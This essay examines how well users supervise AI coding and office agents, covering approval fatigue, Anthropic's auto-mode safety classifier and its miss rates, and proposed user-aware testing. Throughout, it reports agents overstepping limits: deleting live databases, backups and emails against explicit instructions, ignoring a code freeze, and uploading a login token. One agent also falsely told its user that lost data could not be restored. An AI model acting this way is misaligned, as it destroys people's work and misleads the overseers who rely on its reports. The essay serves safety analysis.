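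Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approving actions one by one. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. They may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start.

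Following the same people over time would show whether individuals change. It would also help to know whether the users who turn on auto-approval are the ones who interrupt, since the averages could combine one group that watches closely with another that doesn't watch. Researchers could also measure how many actions pass between an agent's mistake and the user's interruption. The delay should be only a few actions if experienced users are getting better at supervision, and it should lengthen if they are growing complacent.

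The most direct test would be to plant harmless faults in practice projects, with the users' consent, and count how many the users catch with and without auto-approval. Counting interruptions can't replace this test, because users may intervene less when there is less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

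### What a longer run takes away

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

A long unattended run gives the user fewer good moments to step in, because with approvals turned off, they have to be watching at the right time to object to an action before it happens. Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

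A long session also leaves more to review. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in programming agents, quotes a report of an eight-hour session in which the agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that didn't work. The reviewer of such a session has to find the first mistake as well as the damage, because later steps may depend on that mistake.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 100 actions has a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. This is a rough guide, because irreversible actions cluster in certain jobs and most of them are what the user wanted. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, a longer run gives it more opportunities to do something permanent.

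Noticing mistakes late can also cancel out much of the benefit of an expert's skill. In the first invoice example, 2.8 of Ruth's tasks per thousand led to harm. Suppose she notices as many mistakes as before, but half of them only after a long run has ended, when she can repair 50% of them instead of 90%. Then 4.4 tasks per thousand lead to harm.

Repair often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and security exploits in which agents affected people's files. Where the reports showed whether the data could be recovered, 23% involved total loss and another 17% partial loss. People are more likely to report lost files than files they quickly restored, so the true shares are probably lower.

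### Approval fatigue

Approving every action by hand is not a reliable alternative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The 93% figure shows that users rarely refuse requests, but it doesn't measure this fatigue, because a careful user of a good agent would also accept most requests. Out of 1,000 requests, users refuse 70. If ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, users could have refused all ten or accepted all ten. Each harmless request gives users more reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. That expectation is usually correct, but it doesn't help them notice a dangerous request.

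Fatigue is partly a product of experience. On his first day, Daniel may read a request carefully without understanding it, while Ruth would understand it but has accepted so many that she may not read it. If she has stopped reading, she loses less protection by turning approvals off than the setting suggests. (Anthropic has since introduced an "auto mode", in which a separate model makes these decisions.)

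Anthropic's own employees have had such problems, and the company keeps an internal log of incidents in which Claude went beyond what the user intended. In one, Claude misinterpreted an instruction and deleted a project's shared branches, which are separate lines of development. In others, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database. Employees do catch some of these actions. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It doesn't report how many cases were in each group, which would have helped show how well manual approval works.

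### Careful users who lost data

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. He also teaches Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases to match a written description. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes how Claude Code used Terraform in February 2026 to delete the database behind his courses, along with two and a half years of students' work.

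Grigorev had several good habits. He was setting up a second website from a new computer, but Terraform's record of his existing servers was still on the old one, so Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev saw that the list of new items was far too long and stopped the agent. As he told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he then instructed the agent to delete only the new items, leave the live system alone and show him the list first. He also had nightly backups.

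Each of these protections failed. Grigorev had turned off permission requests, so the agent had already created some items by the time he stopped it. He then copied the old record across for comparison, and didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it over the new one. When the agent proposed deleting everything with a single Terraform command, this sounded reasonable to Grigorev because he thought the record listed only the new items, but it now listed the live system. Deleting the database also deleted its backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

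Grigorev told Rootly that he would never have unpacked that record and run that command by hand, because he knows exactly what the command does. But the agent was carrying out the steps, so he didn't see the one fact that would have made him apply that knowledge. His confidence also led him to reject good advice that a novice might have accepted. Claude had recommended keeping the two websites separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

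Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so her case is hard to blame on ignorance of AI. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had spent weeks trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

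In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to make room for more. That process dropped her instruction, and the agent began clearing her mail. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was working from. In its notes, the agent mentions moving old messages to the trash, where email services usually keep them for a while, so the damage may have been partly reversible.

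According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, Yue called this a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. Starting with a test inbox was still sensible. An agent that fails 10% of the time has only about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without failing, so 30 clean runs are evidence of reliability, but only on similar inboxes. This fault appeared when the inbox was large, so more tests on a small one would have made her more confident without revealing it.

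The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin is a less clear example of a practised user, because he was still trying out Replit's programming agent when it deleted his live database in July 2025. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent ignored a freeze he had declared on all changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

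He later told Fortune that with more experience "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage and been better able to repair it. Replit has since begun separating test databases from live ones automatically, which protects even users who don't know about the problem.

Less famous cases are similar. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. Most of the people involved were experienced developers. Nobody reported noticing the problem before the agent acted, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage. Their interventions fully contained the problem in only six cases. One person typed "STOP" while Gemini CLI was making unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking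 whether this would destroy unsaved work.

A developer who prevents an accident has little to report, so these counts don't show that experts never anticipate accidents. Yan also picked cases with detailed records and coded all of them alone. The study is more useful for showing how protection fails. In five cases, users relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. In 17, a real control existed, but users couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Even a correct understanding wasn't always enough to prevent harm. One developer wrote rules forbidding dangerous commands, and Gemini CLI listed 14 of them as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice.

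Backups helped most when the agent couldn't reach them. Baude, the law professor, recovered his notes because Dropbox kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach, as Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, and its recent backups. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent had found an access token that allowed more than the company realised, and that the company eventually got its data back.

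Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television production in October 2026. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Whichever was to blame, users of agents need a backup that the agent can't delete and that somebody has tried to restore.

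### When an update breaks a habit

Users develop habits around how a particular version of an agent behaves. Suppose Ruth's agent stops after each folder to ask whether it should continue, and she uses these pauses to check the files. A new model then asks fewer questions because it is usually right. Ruth is as careful as before, but she no longer has the pauses, and she may not realise how much she depended on them until a mistake gets through.

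Users could easily come to depend on an agent pausing to check with them. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Across all tasks, 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. If a developer trained the next model to ask less often, many users would lose a check they had never set up themselves.

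An update can also make a reasonable habit harmful. Some people keep long Claude Code sessions to retain context. Returning to yesterday's session was a defensible way to do this, but it became a poor choice as soon as the idle-session bug was introduced. Anthropic couldn't warn anyone because it didn't yet know about the bug.

Yan describes a Claude Code user who kept safety rules in files inside project folders, as the product's documentation allowed. Claude loaded these rules only when it opened a file with one particular tool. But in auto mode it had instructions to prefer general-purpose commands, which bypassed that tool, so it never read the rules. One command inserted an invisible character that corrupted a document. The user noticed days later, when the corrupted version was already in the backups, and restoring from them brought the fault back.

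In another of Yan's cases, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's automatic checks and project permissions for three days, and the product's diagnostic tool reported no problem. A change of mode can also make users safer without their noticing. When users enter auto mode, Claude Code drops some of their broadest permissions, such as a rule that lets it run any command without asking.

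All these examples involve changes to the product around the model. Well-documented losses that began with a new model alone are hard to find, perhaps because users would first have to know that an old habit had been protecting them. Experts have more to lose from such changes than novices because they have more habits that could stop working. But they are also better able to notice when the agent behaves differently, as many did in the spring of 2026.

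### How far to trust experts' confidence

Experienced people can be badly wrong about effects they encounter every day. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

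The slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR's February update (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, although both ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore considers the new figures unreliable and is redesigning the study.

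People may have kept overestimating AI's benefits even after it stopped slowing them down. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value, which could reflect either skill or enthusiasm. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who had each given at least two estimates of tenfold gains or more. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

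None of this research measured safety, but safety habits are hard to judge for the same reason. Ruth doesn't see what would have happened if she had given the agent the whole job at once, just as a developer who uses AI doesn't see how long the same task would have taken without it. Safety is harder to judge than speed, because every task takes a measurable amount of time, whereas serious harm is rare.

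Suppose a habit halves the risk of lasting harm from 2% to 1% of tasks. After 100 tasks, 37% of people with the habit will have avoided harm, but so will 13% of people without it. Someone in that 13% could sincerely recommend whatever they did instead, which is one way untested folk rules survive. The other 63% of people with the habit will have suffered harm at least once, and some may abandon it.

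Experienced users' reports are still worth considering, and their confidence deserves more trust when it concerns something they have checked directly. The developers in METR's study misjudged their speed, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about whether their code worked. Experiments also support one of experienced users' most popular habits, starting again with a complete request.

Grigorev was confident in his backups but had not fully tested whether he could restore from them. He now has a program that builds a database from the latest backup every night and checks that it works. Ruth could take a few minutes to test yesterday's copy of the invoice folder in a similar way, but she can't test whether she will look up the next time file names start to disappear.

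## Moving the protection into products and tests

A product that did some of Ruth's work would protect her and Daniel, even when nobody was watching. Developers and researchers have built tools that replicate most of her habits, with mixed results.

### Restating the request

Some users restart the conversation with a complete request, which software could write for them before every reply. Liu and colleagues built a system that does this, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's average score by about 20 points. A memory program that looks up what the user said earlier raised the score by only about 3 points.

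A less demanding method is to repeat the earlier requirements before each new one. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 542 small Python tasks. Each task began with a simple function, followed by seven requests for changes, such as checking the input or keeping a log. After each change, the researchers reran the original tests to see whether the old behaviour still worked.

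They compared the recap with a "verification gate", which restores earlier work automatically. If a new version passes fewer tests than the previous one, the gate gives the model the last version that passed and lets it try once more. The table shows how far the share of passed tests fell between the first version and the eighth.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.8 points | 44.5 points |
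| Recap | 11.1 points | 40.3 points |
| Verification gate | 3.2 points | 28.8 points |
| Both | 3.5 points | 33.8 points |

DeepSeek-V3's final score was 4.3 points higher with the recap than without it, but it was already 3.6 points higher before the recap began, so the recap itself did very little. One reason may be that most failures did not come from forgetting. The researchers examined 384 failures and attributed 21% to lost context and 56% to new code that conflicted with older requirements.

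The gate worked much better, but it needs tests that already exist. An invoice folder has none, so someone would first have to define what counts as damage. Both models are also old now.

Restating a request can even add a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a written specification that separates settled requirements from open questions, and warns that rewriting does harm when it "silently turns ambiguity into authority". If the agent restated the request so that invoices with matching numbers counted as duplicates, Ruth might spot the error, but Daniel might approve it along with everything else.

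### Summarising or clearing the history

Many agents already compact long sessions into summaries, which is how Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated her case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. They told it to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user gave permission. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but did not permit any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the rule.

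When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so keeping a rule in the context doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. A product could enforce this rule by withholding the delete tool until the user confirms.

Wang and colleagues also built a program that collects such rules in a separate list and attaches it to the summary. The program preserved over 90% of the rules in three kinds of long session, while the usual methods preserved 17% on average.

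Standard tests can easily miss this problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long programming and research tasks. The timing of compaction made little difference to the scores of the two models with large context windows that compacted regularly. But on programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and about two were missing after the tenth.

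In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but it can't recover a dropped rule that was only in the conversation. A developer who tracks only task scores could therefore remove a user's protection without noticing.

Clearing the history is still attractive because Huang and colleagues found that models often answered as well with about an eighth of the context. But they measured the quality of replies, and a good reply can break a rule that the user set an hour earlier.

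### Finding the turn that went wrong

A restart discards correct interpretations along with the wrong one. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a more selective repair. The paper's system, Loci, records how the assistant interpreted each of the user's answers. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci calculates which interpretation is most likely to have ruled out what the user wanted.

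Suppose Ruth wants an agent to find a particular invoice, and it proposes the wrong one. It took her answers to mean that the invoice dates from before June and comes from a British supplier. Three other invoices are possible, and Loci gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The date excludes the first two and the supplier excludes the last two. An interpretation's score is the total probability of the invoices it excludes, so the date scores 90% and the supplier 40%. (The scores can add up to more than 100% because both interpretations may be wrong.) Loci discards an interpretation with a high score, asks the user about one with a medium score, and otherwise lets the agent carry on.

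The researchers tested Loci mainly on the game Twenty Questions. The table gives the average number of extra exchanges needed after the first failure.

| Test | Restart | Best other method | Loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions with planted errors | 63.8 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| Twenty Questions with the model's own errors | 41.8 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Booking conversations with planted errors | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

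When the errors were the model's own, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra exchanges than the best alternative, depending on the game category. It also needed 41% fewer exchanges than the model that had made the errors did when the researchers asked it to find them, which is a good reason to give repair to a separate program.

Restarting did badly in Twenty Questions, but this is weak evidence against the users' habit because the simulated restart kept only the fact that one guess was wrong. A skilled user starts again with a complete request. In the booking conversations, where a few direct questions recovered the lost details, restarting worked nearly as well as Loci.

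A greater limitation is that Loci starts only after the user rejects an answer. Daniel accepted the message that the folder was tidy, so Loci would not have started. Correcting an interpretation also doesn't restore a lost file. Loci needs a finite list of things the user might want, and it assumes that the user's goal doesn't change.

### Asking before guessing

The agent could have avoided the problem by asking whether two suppliers might use the same invoice number. Models differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks that lacked some information, and each had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work and Claude asked its first at 50%, by which time an agent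 may already have deleted something.

Asking more often doesn't guarantee useful questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, using either the original instructions or a simulated user's phrasing of them. Average completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the simulated users' phrasing. It was 50% for simulated subject experts and 40% for simulated older adults. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss.

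In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on the user's request but did it wrong. In another 11%, the user had told the agent to stop, for example to wait for approval, and the automatic check counted the stop as a failure. Training an agent on these scores would teach it to ignore cautious users. A language model simulated all the people, so the differences between groups may not match those between real users.

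An agent that asks good questions may still not do the work well. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents question a simulated client before they build new software. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on a test of how well it understood the requirements, but its software passed every check on only 67 of the 100 tasks.

Questions also take the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that extra questions often did not improve results or made them worse. The paper describes a model trained to ask only relevant questions that the user could probably answer. On unclear programming tasks, the model matched GPT-5's success rate of only about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

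### Restore points and automatic checks

Some products already let users return to an earlier state, but *Sharp Tools* found that people often don't use this feature. A product could instead copy the affected files before every risky action and store them where the agent can't delete them. Daniel could then recover from a loss, but he would still have to notice it himself. Restoring files also wouldn't recall an email or reverse a payment.

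Automatic checks can stop an action before it does damage. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic replaced most permission requests with such checks. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without approval. A separate model decides whether to allow most other actions, such as running commands. It first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything the filter flags.

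This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. If it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the product stops and asks the user. Another check scans web pages and files for planted instructions that might hijack the agent.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the filter, so it may do worse on new ones. An employee had refused or someone had flagged each of the 52, so the sample leaves out mistakes that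 nobody noticed, which are the ones Daniel most needs an automatic check to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Vague requests may therefore weaken the check, and inexperienced users probably write more of them.

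Allowing edits inside the project folder makes sense for programmers, who can review and reverse them with version control. Few accounts offices have version control, and an agent there could overwrite an invoice in the project folder without triggering the check. Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise turn approvals off, and warns that it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

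### Whose job is it?

Developers could make models that need no special handling, or products that draw users into checking the work. Laban and colleagues favor the first approach and want developers to make models reliable over a whole conversation. In *Building AI products* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans also argued against making users learn special handling, but he suggested treating this as a product problem, assuming that models will get things wrong. People in AI often respond to a bad answer by telling users they asked the wrong question or asked it badly. Evans replies that consumer computing did not spread by making people learn commands, and that "you have to move towards the users".

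The best argument for relying on better models is that they protect everyone from the first day. Advice reaches only people who look for it, and they have to relearn it when the model changes. Several groups are trying to fix the problem through training. *Found in Conversation* reports large gains in small models, and *MAIGO* (2026) proposes another training method that uses cleaned-up conversation histories. General progress in models also helps, as Potts and Sudhof found when they gave old requests to newer models.

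In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof argue for products that encourage users to question and refine the work. The strongest reason is that some information exists only in the user's head. A model can't know that two of the office's suppliers use the same numbers unless that fact is in a file or someone provides it. The user also decides what counts as a good result. Potts and Sudhof add that even experts can slip into accepting answers uncritically, so designers should encourage everyone to check.

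But their evidence is correlational, and they haven't tested a product designed this way. They also acknowledge that this design could make users less satisfied in the moment, which a company may be reluctant to accept if its customers can switch to a smoother product. Answering an agent's questions also takes time. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day and spends 20 seconds on each of three questions per task loses 20 minutes a day. If most of those questions are pointless, approval fatigue will soon lead users to answer the useful ones without thinking.

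*PersonaCUABench* gives some reason to doubt that better models will close the gap without these changes. Each of the nine recent models tested lost between 28% and 45% of its score when simulated people made the requests, and models that scored higher on the original instructions did not lose a clearly smaller share. Results from nine recent models can't establish a long-term trend, though, and models have clearly improved at handling some kinds of incomplete requests, especially in programming.

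Better models could also make users less attentive. In the invoice example, 17 of Daniel's tasks per thousand lead to harm, compared with 2.8 of Ruth's. If a new model made half as many mistakes but both users stopped checking its work, the rate for Daniel, the novice, would fall to 10 per thousand, but the rate for Ruth, the expert, would rise to 5.

The two approaches are compatible if products interrupt users only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, so confirming only those would mean about eight questions per thousand actions. The product could handle the rest with restore points and automatic checks. However, the agent or the product must first recognise that an action is irreversible. That can be difficult when the task seems harmless, as it did for the agent that was meant to clean up test copies but followed Windows pointers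 into a developer's working files.

### How medicine and carmaking count the user

Makers of medical devices have to consider who will use a device, and they can't assume that the user is an expert. A nurse and a patient at home may make different mistakes with the same pump. In its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Under that recommendation, a pump for both nurses and patients would be tested with at least 30 people.

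These people use the final design in realistic conditions and perform every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. They receive only the training real users would get, and the manufacturer's employees normally can't take part. Testers record close calls as well as mistakes, so the results show when a user narrowly prevented harm. The international standard IEC 62366-1 similarly requires manufacturers to describe the intended users and evaluate the final design for dangerous mistakes, but it sets no fixed sample size.

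Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, while one that affects one in a hundred has only a 14% chance.

Carmakers go further and grade how much protection the driver provides. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for cars' electronic systems, engineers rate each dangerous failure by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how many people could avoid the harm (called controllability).

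| Class | Description | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

The rating affects how strictly engineers must design the car. If a failure could kill someone and the situation is common, a C3 rating leads to the strictest level, D. A C2 rating lowers it to C, and a C1 rating to B. A manufacturer can therefore rely on the driver's skill to justify a less strict level, but has to support that claim with evidence. For C2, a test with 20 valid results can be enough. If all 20 drivers succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would. Showing with the same confidence that at least 99% would succeed takes 299 drivers with no failures.

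In the invoice example, Ruth catches and repairs 72% of the agent's harmful mistakes, and Daniel 15%. These are shares of mistakes, not of people, but if the same thresholds applied, both users would fall into C3, and a developer would get no credit for relying on users like Ruth.

The comparison with cars and medical devices has limits. ISO 26262 is about licensed drivers who are fit to drive, while anyone can start using an agent. Drivers usually feel a braking fault at once, but the office learned about its missing invoices only when a supplier complained. A pump has a limited set of critical tasks, whereas people give general agents jobs the developer never considered. An agent can also change with every update, so last month's test results may not apply to the current version.

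### What exists for AI

In May 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that combines three kinds of evaluation: model testing; red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail; and field testing, in which people use it as they normally would. Evaluators can therefore compare what a model can do with what happens when someone uses it.

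ARIA's pilot tested chatbots on discussing television programmes without spoilers, planning meals and giving travel advice. These tasks are useful for developing a method, but they don't involve harmful actions an agent could take, such as deleting someone's files. Evaluators also learn little about novices from field testing unless they recruit enough of them and report their results separately.

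Some duties in the European Union's AI Act come closer to taking the user into account. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer (the organisation or professional using the system). Article 14 requires them to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

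These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

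An agent that tidies invoices would probably not count as high-risk, and someone who uses an agent only for private purposes isn't a deployer. The Act also doesn't set a minimum number of novice testers or require separate results for them. A developer could consider the deployer's expected experience without watching someone like Daniel use the product.

### A test that counts the user

A developer could test an office agent in six steps:

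1. Recruit people by kind of experience. A short practical test sorts them into four groups: people who know both the agent and the subject, only the agent, only the subject, or neither. The developer's employees don't take part.
2. Give everyone four tasks in a copy of a realistic folder. Describe the goal of each task, but let people write their own requests.
3. Plant a harmful fault in one of the four tasks, such as deleting invoices that share a number. Record who notices it in time and who repairs it. Afterwards, show it to anyone who missed it and let them try to repair it.
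4. Forbid new sessions in two of the tasks and allow them in the other two. Log every restart, rewording, interruption and restored file.
5. Report the results for each group separately. Give an overall average only alongside the mix of users behind it, because the wrong mix can overstate reliability.
6. Repeat the test after each model update.

The planted fault is necessary because natural ones are too rare. If an agent makes a harmful mistake on 2% of tasks, 100 people who each do four tasks will encounter only about eight. The developer can estimate how often natural faults occur by running each group's opening requests hundreds of times without anyone present, but still needs people to measure whether users notice and repair faults.

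The cost depends mainly on how precise the results have to be. The estimates below assume two hours per participant, at $75 an hour for payment, recruitment and supervision. That rate is a guess, and people who know the agent but not the subject may be expensive to find.

| People per group | Total | Similar in size to | Margin of error for the share who notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | The FDA's minimum for four groups | ±25 points | $9,000 |
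| 100 | 400 | The customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues (451 people) | ±10 points | $60,000 |
| 325 | 1,300 | The Oxford medical trial (1,298 people) | ±5 points | $195,000 |

The smallest version has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Ruth, who notices 80% of faults, and Daniel, who notices 30%. It would usually miss a fall from 60% to 50% after an update. Detecting that fall with the same reliability takes nearly 390 people per group. A developer could compromise by testing 60 people after each small update and 400 after each major one. Testing twelve small updates and two major ones a year would cost $228,000.

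Studying how people change with practice would be much more expensive. Hong and colleagues offered their participants a total of nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory sessions, which would cost about $1.8 million at $75 an hour. A two-hour test can't show whether someone will still be watching the agent after months without an accident, and people are probably more alert when they know researchers are observing them. The developer could check this more cheaply by asking some regular users for permission to plant a harmless fault in their practice projects months later.
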